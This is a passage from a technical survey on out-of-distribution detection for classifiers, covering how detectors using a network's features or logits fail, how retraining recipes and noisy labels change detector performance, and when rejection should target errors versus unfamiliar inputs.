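Shafaei and colleagues deliberately separate rejection from classification. Their detector rejects inputs from outside the source distribution, unlike abstention methods, which reject inputs the classifier is likely to mislabel. They reason that the classifier can then process the remaining inputs under its usual assumptions. They also found that a more accurate classifier did not make a better OOD detector on average. The softmax threshold and ODIN both worked better on VGG than on ResNet, although the ResNet networks were better classifiers.

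### Confident errors and unneeded rejections

One clear advantage of a separate model is that it can detect unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because that task doesn't require features that distinguish dogs from vehicles. A second model with different features might still detect the difference. In OD-test, a detector that compared an input's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image was more accurate on average than a threshold on softmax confidence, even though it had no learned features.

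The disadvantage is that the detector has no information about which unfamiliar inputs the classifier labels correctly. Among the classifiers that Averly and Chao tested on ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 labels 36.2% of the images correctly and the largest CLIP model 87.7%, so on at least 51.5% of the images one is right and the other wrong. A separate detector with a fixed threshold makes the same decision on such an image whichever classifier is in use, so it either accepts an image that one classifier mislabels or rejects an image that the other labels correctly. Its error rates with the two classifiers therefore add up to at least 51.5%, an average of about 26%, regardless of how it works or how much data it was trained on.

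Engineers can reduce these mistakes by using labelled examples to choose a new threshold for each classifier. This changes how many images the detector rejects, but not how it ranks them. If it ranks sketches as more suspicious than cartoons, it will reject the sketches first, even when the classifier it is paired with classifies sketches well and cartoons badly.

The number of errors a separate detector catches therefore depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the classifier tends to get wrong. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the monitor that checked image statistics without using the network did barely better than random rejection on ordinary landing images. It could have been useful if most errors had come from very dark or washed-out images.

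A density model's output is more likely to be related to a classifier's errors if the model has access to the classifier. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a density model to a classifier's features instead of to the images, and found that the classifier's errors tend to occur where the density model assigns low probability. They tested their detector on ordinary test images that the classifier got wrong, as well as on OOD inputs and deliberately altered ones.

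Recent work with separate models has mostly kept to the older test of how well a detector recognises OOD images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* reports this for its Glow models, and Li and colleagues evaluated the Diffusion Transformer in the same way. They also examined the features of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images from the internet, which engineers could place in front of a different classifier. Even a linear classifier trained on examples of both groups fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC when separating ImageNet features from those of similar but new classes. This sets a limit on how well a detector can recognise new classes from those features, but it does not measure how many of a classifier's errors the detector would catch.

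## Detectors that read the classifier's own features and outputs

Most post-hoc detectors compute their scores from the classifier's features or logits, so they can only use information that the classifier has kept. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes them unsuitable for detecting OOD inputs. A feature-based score such as the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. A logit-based score such as the maximum softmax probability measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. An input from another distribution can have features close to those of the training images and also get a confident prediction.

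### Features that do not separate the groups

The classifier's last layer computes the logits from the features, $f(x) = W h(x) + b$. Like the earlier layers, it can lose information but cannot restore it. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, every score computed from the features or the logits is the same for both. The last layer may lose more information. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. A feature-based detector can therefore register changes that a logit-based one misses.

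In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images from these classes correctly. They then gave it images of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the model to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

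A network with 1,000 classes needs more varied features. To test how well these separate ID from OOD images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both and tried it on new ones. They call it an oracle because designers don't normally have examples of the OOD inputs their detector will meet. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from the textures dataset, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the groups on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error, which no feature-based method can avoid.

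That description is slightly too strong. The Mahalanobis score can produce a curved boundary, so it could in principle separate groups that a linear oracle, with its flat boundary, cannot. The oracle also used only the features just before the logits, whereas the full detector by Lee and colleagues uses several layers, and the earlier ones may retain details that the last one loses. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of what last-layer features can support, which is still relevant to most scores in common use.

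A possible cause, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, is that supervised training on images from a single domain compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. This makes a detector less sensitive to covariate shift, but it does not always lead to errors. If a change of lighting leaves both the features and a correct answer unchanged, there is no reason to reject the image. Suppressing a direction is more serious when it would have distinguished a dog from a cat.

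### Useful directions among irrelevant ones

A detector can score inputs poorly even when the features contain the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, counts deviations in every direction, including those in which ID and OOD inputs do not differ. Those directions add only noise to the score, and a large network may have hundreds of them.

A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is one class, with $d$ independent features that each have a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only in the first feature, where their average is shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations. When $d$ is large,

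$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{d+\delta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a shift of 4 standard deviations, a detector that used only the first feature would be almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.99. With 32 features the AUROC is about 0.88, and with 768, the number in a ViT-B/16, it is about 0.61. The OOD inputs are equally unusual in all three cases.

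Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. They applied it to ID and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear oracle. Their features contained the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance gave too much weight to other directions.

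A designer could not copy this selection, because it requires the OOD images. It also does not carry over from one OOD set to another, since a direction that is irrelevant for one kind of unfamiliar image may be essential for another. With a small vision transformer, the 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist much worse.

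Some detectors, such as ViM and the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone. The relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. On ImageNet-OOD, both detectors helped with ResNets but did little for vision transformers, and sometimes made the results worse.

Ignoring part of the training statistics can improve detection. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The resulting feature model described ImageNet less accurately, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. The Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to the directions in which training features vary least, and this result suggests that those directions mostly added noise. *Decodable but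 Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) attributes a similar weakness to the same weighting.

Balachandran measured how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings with documents, text and images, a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to ID data did as well. This result supports Li and colleagues' finding in other kinds of data, but it comes from a single independent researcher.

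The same study found a case in which the test was flawed. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, when memos served as the OOD class. But the network had been trained to recognise memos, and the detector had been fitted partly on them. After Balachandran removed memos from both training sets and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. If the original classifier labelled memos correctly, the detector was right to accept them, and the AUROC was low only because they were labelled OOD.

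### Doubt between labels and doubt about origin

Logit-based scores have all the limits of the features they come from, and they also treat *label uncertainty* as if it were *OOD uncertainty*. Li and colleagues distinguish the two. Label uncertainty is doubt about which known class an input belongs to, while OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution.

Many ImageNet photographs are hard to label because they show objects from several classes. Earlier researchers had asked people to list all the labels that apply. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about images with several valid labels than about other ID images. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6, even though the multi-label images came from the same collection as the training data.

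A classifier can also label an OOD image confidently. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with confidence in the same range as for real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. On the "striped" class from the textures dataset, logit-based scores did about as well as chance because ImageNet classifiers were as confident about stripes as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the usual 95% threshold. Energy and the other logit-based scores accepted more than 60%.

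Li and colleagues report a similar failure with text. Their classifier was BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Multi-NLI covers several genres, such as fiction and conversation. Logit-based detectors accepted 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, which are based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of examples from QNLI, which are adapted from a question-answering dataset.

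The SNLI result is a failure only if a detector should flag every change of source. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART can answer its examples correctly, and it may be right to accept them at the same rate as ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues do not report BART's accuracy on the accepted SNLI examples, which is needed to decide this.

They raise a related objection themselves, that using a classifier's predictions to detect changes in an image's appearance works against the classifier's design. Engineers design networks and training methods to keep predictions the same when an image is shifted, darkened or otherwise changed without altering its class. A classifier that handles such changes better therefore shows less sign of them in its output.

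### Larger models and ensembles

A network trained on more varied images should have more features that separate new classes from known ones. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest being a version of DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability accepted 77% of images with ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. The linear oracle still made errors with that model, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle at every model size. Using OOD data to choose the principal components removed much of the difference between the scores and the oracle, so irrelevant directions remained a problem in large models.

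Pretraining may improve detection partly because the pretraining data includes images of the supposedly new classes. In a broader comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than other networks with similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from the classes used as unknowns in the test. This may help if a deployed system will encounter the same classes, but it makes the test a poor guide to how the system will handle others.

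More recent models still have difficulty when new classes closely resemble known ones. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but ImageNet labels it as an electric ray. They tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best combination used DINOv3-7B, a network pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, and a newer form of the relative Mahalanobis distance. It still accepted 64.4% of the new-class images at the 95% threshold. With ResNet-50, even the best detector accepted 80.2%.

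These images are harder than most that a system would receive, because people had already mistaken each one for a known class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed of the same animal. Even so, each image the detector accepted is an error it missed.

Another approach is to use several plausible models instead of one. An *ensemble* does this by training several networks separately, and Bayesian methods estimate a distribution over the weights $\theta$ of one network. Either way, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction has two parts:

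$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + \mathcal{I}(y;\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. If every model gives "cat" and "dog" equal probability, all the uncertainty is in the first term on the right. If half the models are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog", all the uncertainty is in the second term. Researchers call the second term *epistemic uncertainty* and hope that models will disagree more about unfamiliar inputs.

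Li and colleagues object that this term shrinks as the ID data grow. With unlimited data, only one set of weights remains plausible, so the disagreement disappears even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer on features from a ResNet-18 trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the plausible weights converged and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary model.

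The experiment is less conclusive for ensembles, which it did not include. A last layer is a linear function, so once the training data fix its weights, they also fix its output for every possible list of features. Whole networks are more flexible, so two of them could agree on every picture of a car or truck and still disagree about a dog, no matter how many cars and trucks they were trained on. But they could also both label the dog a truck, and then the ensemble would not flag it either.

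### Detector failures and encoder failures

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, ran a similar diagnosis on networks that predict properties such as stiffness in crystalline materials. These networks output a number instead of a class, so they have no class logits, and the benchmark's detectors use only their features. Yu and colleagues divided the materials by 15 rules, such as whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic structure. The larger group under each rule supplied the ID data, and the smaller group supplied the OOD data. With five properties and four network designs, this gave 264 usable settings.

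None of the 15 detectors did much better than guessing. The best on average, which compared each material's features with those of the most similar training material, had a mean AUROC of 0.531. Yu and colleagues also trained supervised probes on labelled ID and OOD features, much like the linear oracle. If a probe succeeds where the detectors fail, the problem is the detection method (a "method bottleneck"). If the probe also fails, the features appear to lack the information needed to tell ID from OOD inputs (an "encoder bottleneck").

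The table compares the probe with the best detector for each property. The last column, calculated from the published errors, gives the range across the four network designs.

| Predicted property | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of best detector | Change in prediction error on OOD materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 | +7% to +11% |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 | +26% to +32% |
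| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0% to +2% |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 | −3% to 0% |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 | +9% to +14% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the first two results to the detectors and the other three to the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features. The first label depends on comparing the probe with the average detector. The probe beats the best detector by only 0.03 to 0.04, less than the 0.05 that Yu and colleagues require for a method bottleneck. Results also differ widely between rules, which the averages don't show. The probe was almost perfect for some divisions, particularly those involving oxides and halides.

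The two moduli show how much the training task matters. Shear modulus measures resistance to a change of shape, and bulk modulus measures resistance to compression. Each dataset contains 10,987 materials from the same database, and Yu and colleagues divided both by the same rules. Yet networks trained to predict shear modulus kept some information about the divisions, while those trained to predict bulk modulus kept almost none. The researchers suggest that bulk modulus depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well without recording finer details of composition or symmetry. Even so, the probe's failure to distinguish even oxides from other materials is surprising and should be checked independently.

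The networks predict bulk modulus and formation energy about as accurately for OOD materials as for ID ones, so the missing information appears to do little harm to these predictions. A detector that flagged the OOD materials would mostly discard good predictions. For phonon frequency, the error is roughly a tenth higher for OOD materials, and neither the probe nor the detectors identify the materials responsible.

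Yu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to remove inaccurate predictions. On a scale from 0 (no better than random rejection) to 1 (rejecting the worst predictions first), eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. A detector based on kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, scored highest. Its mean AUROC for detecting OOD materials was only 0.512, so it would have looked almost useless in a benchmark that measured only OOD detection. These figures come from one training run, and the detectors still missed most of the unreliable predictions.

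### What changes when the goal is to catch errors

The table below shows what an ideal detector should do with five kinds of input and what a score based on label uncertainty tends to do.

| Input and classifier's answer | If the goal is to detect OOD inputs | If the goal is to catch errors | Label-uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, clear image, right answer | accept | accept | accepts |
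| Known class, ambiguous image, wrong answer | accept | reject | rejects |
| Changed appearance, confident right answer | reject | accept | accepts |
| New class, hesitant answer | reject | reject | rejects |
| New class, confident answer | reject | reject | accepts |

The score behaves as an error detector should in four rows, but as an OOD detector should in only two. The second row shows the failure that Li and colleagues demonstrate with ambiguous ID images. If a classifier gives cat and dog a 50% probability each, and those probabilities are accurate, its answer will be wrong half the time, so rejecting the image may be sensible whether it is ID or OOD. This also helps explain why softmax was the best of Averly and Chao's five scores at finding misclassified ID images.

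Label uncertainty is an imperfect guide to error even on familiar inputs. Given a photograph of a desk with a computer monitor on it, a classifier may assign similar probabilities to "desk" and "monitor". A user might accept either answer, in which case rejecting the image would gain nothing. Classifiers also make confident mistakes on known classes, and a confidence threshold high enough to catch them would also reject many right answers.

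The last row is a failure by either standard, because dogs that a classifier confidently labels as trucks come from another distribution and have the wrong label. If their features also match those of real trucks, no score computed from the classifier's last layer can separate them from real trucks, whichever standard researchers use to judge the detector.

The criticism by Li and colleagues is compatible with Guérin and colleagues' view that monitors should be judged by the wrong predictions they discard. Guérin and colleagues ask which inputs a detector should reject, while Li and colleagues examine whether the classifier's features and outputs contain enough information to identify OOD inputs. For new classes, both questions concern the same inputs. For mild changes of appearance, Li and colleagues also often prefer a classifier that handles them to a detector that flags them.

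Their recommendations differ more than their criticisms. Li and colleagues recommend that future methods estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Even a perfect method of this kind would accept in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong, as the simulated detector of Guérin and colleagues did.

Engineers who want to catch errors could adapt the probe from *MOOD*. They would label the classifier's answers as right or wrong, instead of labelling examples as ID or OOD, then train a probe on the features and test it on new examples. If the probe worked well, it would show that the features contain useful information about errors, and it could serve as a detector for similar inputs. If it failed, engineers would have reason to look elsewhere, such as in earlier layers or a second network, before trying another score on the same features. The probe would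 need fresh labels for each new kind of input, because a direction in the features that separates right answers from wrong ones on blurred photographs may not do so on images of dogs.

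## How retraining the classifier changes what its detector can find

Retraining a classifier changes its features and logits, so a detector that uses them may work better or worse afterwards, even if the network's architecture and list of classes stay the same. Engineers may retrain to add data, correct labels or adopt a training recipe that gives higher accuracy. They can infer little from the classifier's new accuracy about how the detector's performance has changed.

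### Fifty-six recipes for one network

All 56 classifiers in *One Model, Many Behaviors* are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and differ only in training recipe. Some were trained adversarially, on images altered to cause errors. Others were trained with data augmentation, which distorts or combines the training images, or with contrastive learning, which first trains the network to give related images similar features. Another group was trained with modern recipes that combine several techniques to reach the highest accuracy.

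The researchers ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every classifier and retuned the detectors' settings for each one. The OOD images came from eight sets, including photographs of unfamiliar objects, handwritten digits, and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. The table gives averages over all detectors and image sets for seven of the classifiers.

| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC | OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold |
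|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.71 | 73% |
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 0.89 | 42% |
| SupCon | 77.4% | 0.79 | 63% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.84 | 53% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.90 | 41% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.87 | 55% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.74 | 63% |

SupCon is a contrastive method. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so a training image may be labeled 60% cat and 40% dog. AugMix combines distorted copies of a single image. The accuracies of these three classifiers differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, but their average AUROCs differ by up to 11 points. The last two rows show modern recipes from widely used software libraries.

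Among classifiers no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (about 76%), out-of-distribution inputs tended to be easier to detect with the more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), and over all 56 classifiers it was close to zero (0.04). The negative correlation is too weak to predict much about any one training recipe, and the differences between classifiers of similar accuracy matter more.

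The ranking of the detectors also changed from one classifier to the next. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing an energy score, did best overall, but its average rank was only 5.15 out of 21. In an analysis of variance, particular pairings of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either factor alone. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%. When the researchers left out the sets most similar to ImageNet, on which all the detectors struggled, the share due to pairings rose to 33%.

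Strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely, explains part of this. MixUp, the TorchVision recipe and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, compress the features, leave fewer of them active and narrow the range of the largest logit. The scores of ID and OOD images then overlap more. With the TorchVision recipe, the classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by 41 percentage points on average, against 3.5 after ordinary training. Most of that gap must be underconfidence, because the classifier is right 81% of the time.

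Detectors that rely on the size of features or logits are sensitive to changes in how the classifier is trained. For example, ReAct clips unusually large feature values, which OOD images often produce in an ordinarily trained network. If a new training recipe changes which images produce large values, clipping may no longer help. ReAct and SCALE had their best or nearly their best results on the original ResNet-50, as did ASH and DICE, which discard some of a network's features or weights. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on that network, so these methods may be too closely fitted to it.

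GRAM was more stable, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points lower with the other training recipes than with the original network. It measures how strongly the network's features vary together at several depths, then checks whether an image's measurements fall within the ranges found in training images of the predicted class. These measurements depend less on the absolute size of the features.

### Accuracy and the treatment of ID errors

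These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that out-of-distribution detection usually works better on more accurate classifiers. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the earlier studies mostly compared networks of different designs and sizes, using the maximum softmax probability or a few other basic scores. Using a larger network may improve both accuracy and detection, while training the same network with a new recipe may improve only accuracy.

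Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, offer another explanation. A more accurate classifier has fewer misclassified ID images, which detectors often confuse with OOD images, so its detector gets a better benchmark result even if the scores are no more informative. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on ID images, the definition of AUROC gives

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

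where the first term compares OOD images with correctly classified ID images, and the second compares them with misclassified ones. The table shows both values for three detectors, averaged over the 56 ResNet-50s. The last column leaves out OOD images and measures how well each detector separates right from wrong answers on ID images.

| Detector | Right ID answers against OOD | Wrong ID answers against OOD | Right against wrong ID answers |
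|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

If the first two columns stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 55% to 76% would add about 5 points to softmax's AUROC. Raising it from 76% to 81% would add only about 1 point, which the other effects of a new recipe could easily outweigh. Accuracy would make no difference to GRAM's AUROC. Softmax's AUROC should therefore rise with accuracy over a wide range, but this trend is a poor reason to expect better detection from a recipe that adds only the last few points of accuracy.

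At the low end, too, accuracy explains only part of the trend. Adversarial training also narrows the gaps between logits, and the average AUROC in the first table is 18 points lower with strong adversarial training than with ordinary training.

GRAM's stability is much less useful for catching the classifier's errors, because GRAM separates right from wrong answers on ID images no better than guessing. Softmax separates them fairly well, but the training recipe can weaken this ability. For classifiers trained with MixUp or CutMix, every detector separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images about as well as from misclassified ones. This suggests that the detectors' scores contained little information about which ID answers were right.

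### Training on wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, which often result when annotators hurry or automatic tools do the labeling. They trained three small networks of different designs on 22 sets of labels. Four sets were clean, six contained real mistakes, and twelve contained artificial mistakes at the same rates as the real ones. They trained each network on each set from three random starts and saved two versions of each run, which gave 396 classifiers. They tested 20 detectors on each classifier, using seven OOD datasets and clean labels for the ID test images.

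With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 points. The next table shows results for five detectors when the training labels contain real mistakes. Clothing1M contains product photographs from shopping websites. Each figure comes from the classifier that worked best with that detector, so typical results were lower.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean labels | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
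|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.660 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.852 | 0.763 |
| KNN | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.910 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.891 |

On Clothing1M, training the classifier on the wrong labels lowered the AUROC of the softmax score by almost 12 points but raised that of the Mahalanobis score by 4. If a team using the softmax score retrained its classifier on cheaper, less accurate labels, its detector could therefore become much worse, even as a Mahalanobis detector improved.

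Softmax does worse because the classifier tends to give low confidence to both OOD images and the ID images it misclassifies. Across all the classifiers, softmax's median AUROC for separating these two groups was only about 0.5, and it was no higher for more accurate classifiers. As wrong labels cause more ID errors, the second term in the equation above gets more weight and lowers the total. Only GRAM, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis score reached a median of 0.6 on this comparison. All four use the network's features, which depend less directly on the predicted class.

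Detection depends on which training labels are wrong, as well as how many. Human annotators tend to confuse certain classes or kinds of image, so a network trained on their labels can learn to be less confident about those and stay confident about the rest. When the mistakes are random, the network can't learn which images are doubtful, so its confidence drops on all of them, and ID images get scores closer to those of OOD images. At the same error rate, random mistakes generally harmed detection more than annotators' mistakes did, even though the classifiers were about equally accurate.

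Feature-based detectors don't work reliably on every network. GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score worked best on a ResNet-18, but were often worse than guessing on the other two architectures. Almost all the detectors also worked better on the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy than on the final checkpoint from the same training run.

Recalibrating the classifier with temperature scaling made softmax a worse OOD detector in this study. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which engineers usually choose so that the classifier's confidence better fits labelled ID images. Pretraining on ImageNet did not remove the effect of wrong labels. When ResNet-50s pretrained this way were trained further to recognise birds or aircraft, random label errors still made new species and aircraft models harder to detect.

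Humblot-Renaux and colleagues question whether a detector should accept ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so low confidence on those images may not be a fault. Low confidence on correctly classified images is harder to defend, because the system must then reject more of them or accept more OOD inputs.

### What the classifier has learned to look for

Anthony and colleagues found that changing one organ in the training images can change which marks a detector finds. They trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright. They then added small squares to the test images, covering 1% of each image, and tried to detect them with the Mahalanobis score. The AUROC was about 6% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the trend reversed,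 and the AUROC was about 4% lower for the brightest squares.

They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. In their account, a hard-to-detect mark becomes easier to detect if it resembles the classifier's region of interest, the part of the image that matters for its task.

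The larger experiment tested 40 detectors and three network designs on images with real marks. The skin photographs came from the ISIC collection and showed lesions with ink or colour charts beside them. The industrial inspection images came from the MVTec collection and showed pills and metal nuts with ink on them. The researchers sorted the marks by how close their average colour was to that of the lesion, pill or nut. On the skin images, red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

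With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This estimate is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone. The researchers repeated the training 25 times, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one training run but doesn't make up for the shortage of red-ink images. More than 2,000 images had small colour charts, and the differences between lesion-like and other colours in these images were mostly under 5 points. When the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, most detectors still did better on lesion-like colours, so the effect cannot be due only to other differences between the photographs.

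The metal-nut results are much weaker evidence, because there were only eight images with blue ink and eight with black, and the two colours were almost equally far from the average colour of the nuts.

For the ISIC images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar marks for detectors that use the network's hidden features, and by 1.5 points for those that rely mainly on its outputs or last features. But the second group often did worse on the similar marks. On colour charts similar to the lesions, none of its 13 detectors had an AUROC above 0.76, while 11 of the 17 in the first group exceeded 0.85.

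Many feature-based scores give little weight to directions in which the training features vary widely, and Anthony and colleagues attribute the larger drop to this. With the Mahalanobis score, a deviation of 6 in a direction with variance 36 adds only 1 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 2 in a direction with variance 1 adds 4. In the skin classifier, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar marks tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47), so a large change of colour can have little effect on the score.

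This explains how a detector can miss a black mark, but it may not explain why the result depends on the classifier's task. Some detectors that learned from the images without using the classifier also did worse on dissimilar colours, so the colours common in the training images may alone cause part of the effect. The heart experiment does not show whether they do, because it changed both the images and what the classifier learned from them.

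Detection also depends on which layer the features come from. With some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. The published comparisons use the best setting for each kind of mark, but a designer has to choose one setting without knowing which marks will appear.

### Two attempts to reduce the colour effect

Anthony and colleagues first retrained the classifier with random changes to the colours and brightness of its training images. Light changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points but had mixed effects on the detectors. KNN's AUROC on dissimilar ink rose from 0.70 to 0.77, while DICE's AUROC on red ink fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Stronger changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points and did not consistently improve the detectors.

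The remedy they favour leaves the classifier unchanged. They use marks of different colours to find the five principal components of the features that best separate similar from dissimilar colours. If these components form the columns of a matrix $U$, the detector replaces the features $h(x)$ with

$$h_{\perp}(x) = (I - UU^{\top})\,h(x)$$

which removes the part of the features that lies along those five directions. The researchers found the components using colour charts and then tested the method on ink. It narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink for several detectors, though not for all, and added very little computing time.

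This requires example marks in several colours, but not the exact marks that will appear later. Removing directions could discard information needed to detect other unfamiliar inputs, so a designer would have to test the detector on those separately. The designer would also have to find the components again after retraining, because they describe the features of one trained network.

### Validating the detector again

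None of these studies follows a working system through an update, but together they give strong reasons to validate a detector again whenever engineers retrain its classifier. With the light colour changes, for example, a routine accuracy test would have shown almost no difference, even though the AUROC had risen by 7 points for some combinations of detector and ink and fallen by 7 points for others.

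After the classifier is retrained, recomputing the feature statistics and setting a new threshold may not be enough. Detection performance varied widely across the 56 ResNet-50s, even with the detectors retuned for each one. Detectors that never use the classifier also need retesting, because the classifier's errors will have changed.

According to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the detectors that lead established benchmarks are usually reliable for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. For classifiers trained with newer recipes or strong regularisation, the paper recommends either methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, or testing detectors on the classifier itself. This advice is for finding OOD inputs, and a designer who also wants to catch ID errors should run the test in any case, because GRAM could not find them.

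Such a test needs labelled examples of ordinary inputs, inputs with a changed appearance and inputs from new classes. After each retraining, engineers can run the new classifier on these examples, mark its answers as right or wrong, and measure error recall and rejection precision separately for each kind of input. Comparing several detectors makes sense because retraining may have changed which one is best. Each kind of input also needs enough errors for a reliable estimate. If a detector rejects 90% of the errors for one kind, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points with 22 errors and about ±3 points with 400.

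A retrained classifier may be worth using even if its detector gets worse. A classifier trained with the TorchVision recipe makes about 50 fewer errors per 1,000 ID images than one trained the ordinary way, but its detectors accept about 206 more of every 1,000 OOD images on average. If the detectors reject about the same number of ID errors with either classifier, the new classifier reduces the total number of wrong answers accepted as long as fewer than about one input in five is OOD. If OOD inputs are more common than that, the engineers would need to find a better detector for the new classifier or keep the old one.

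## The rejection rule that minimises expected cost

Which inputs a system should reject depends on how common OOD inputs are and how much each kind of mistake matters, as did the decision whether to adopt a retrained classifier. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the optimal rule for when the ID and OOD distributions are known exactly. The rule adds a term for the classifier's likely error to a term for how much more typical the input is of OOD data than of ID data, so in general neither an error detector nor an OOD detector is optimal by itself.

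### Costs of answering and rejecting

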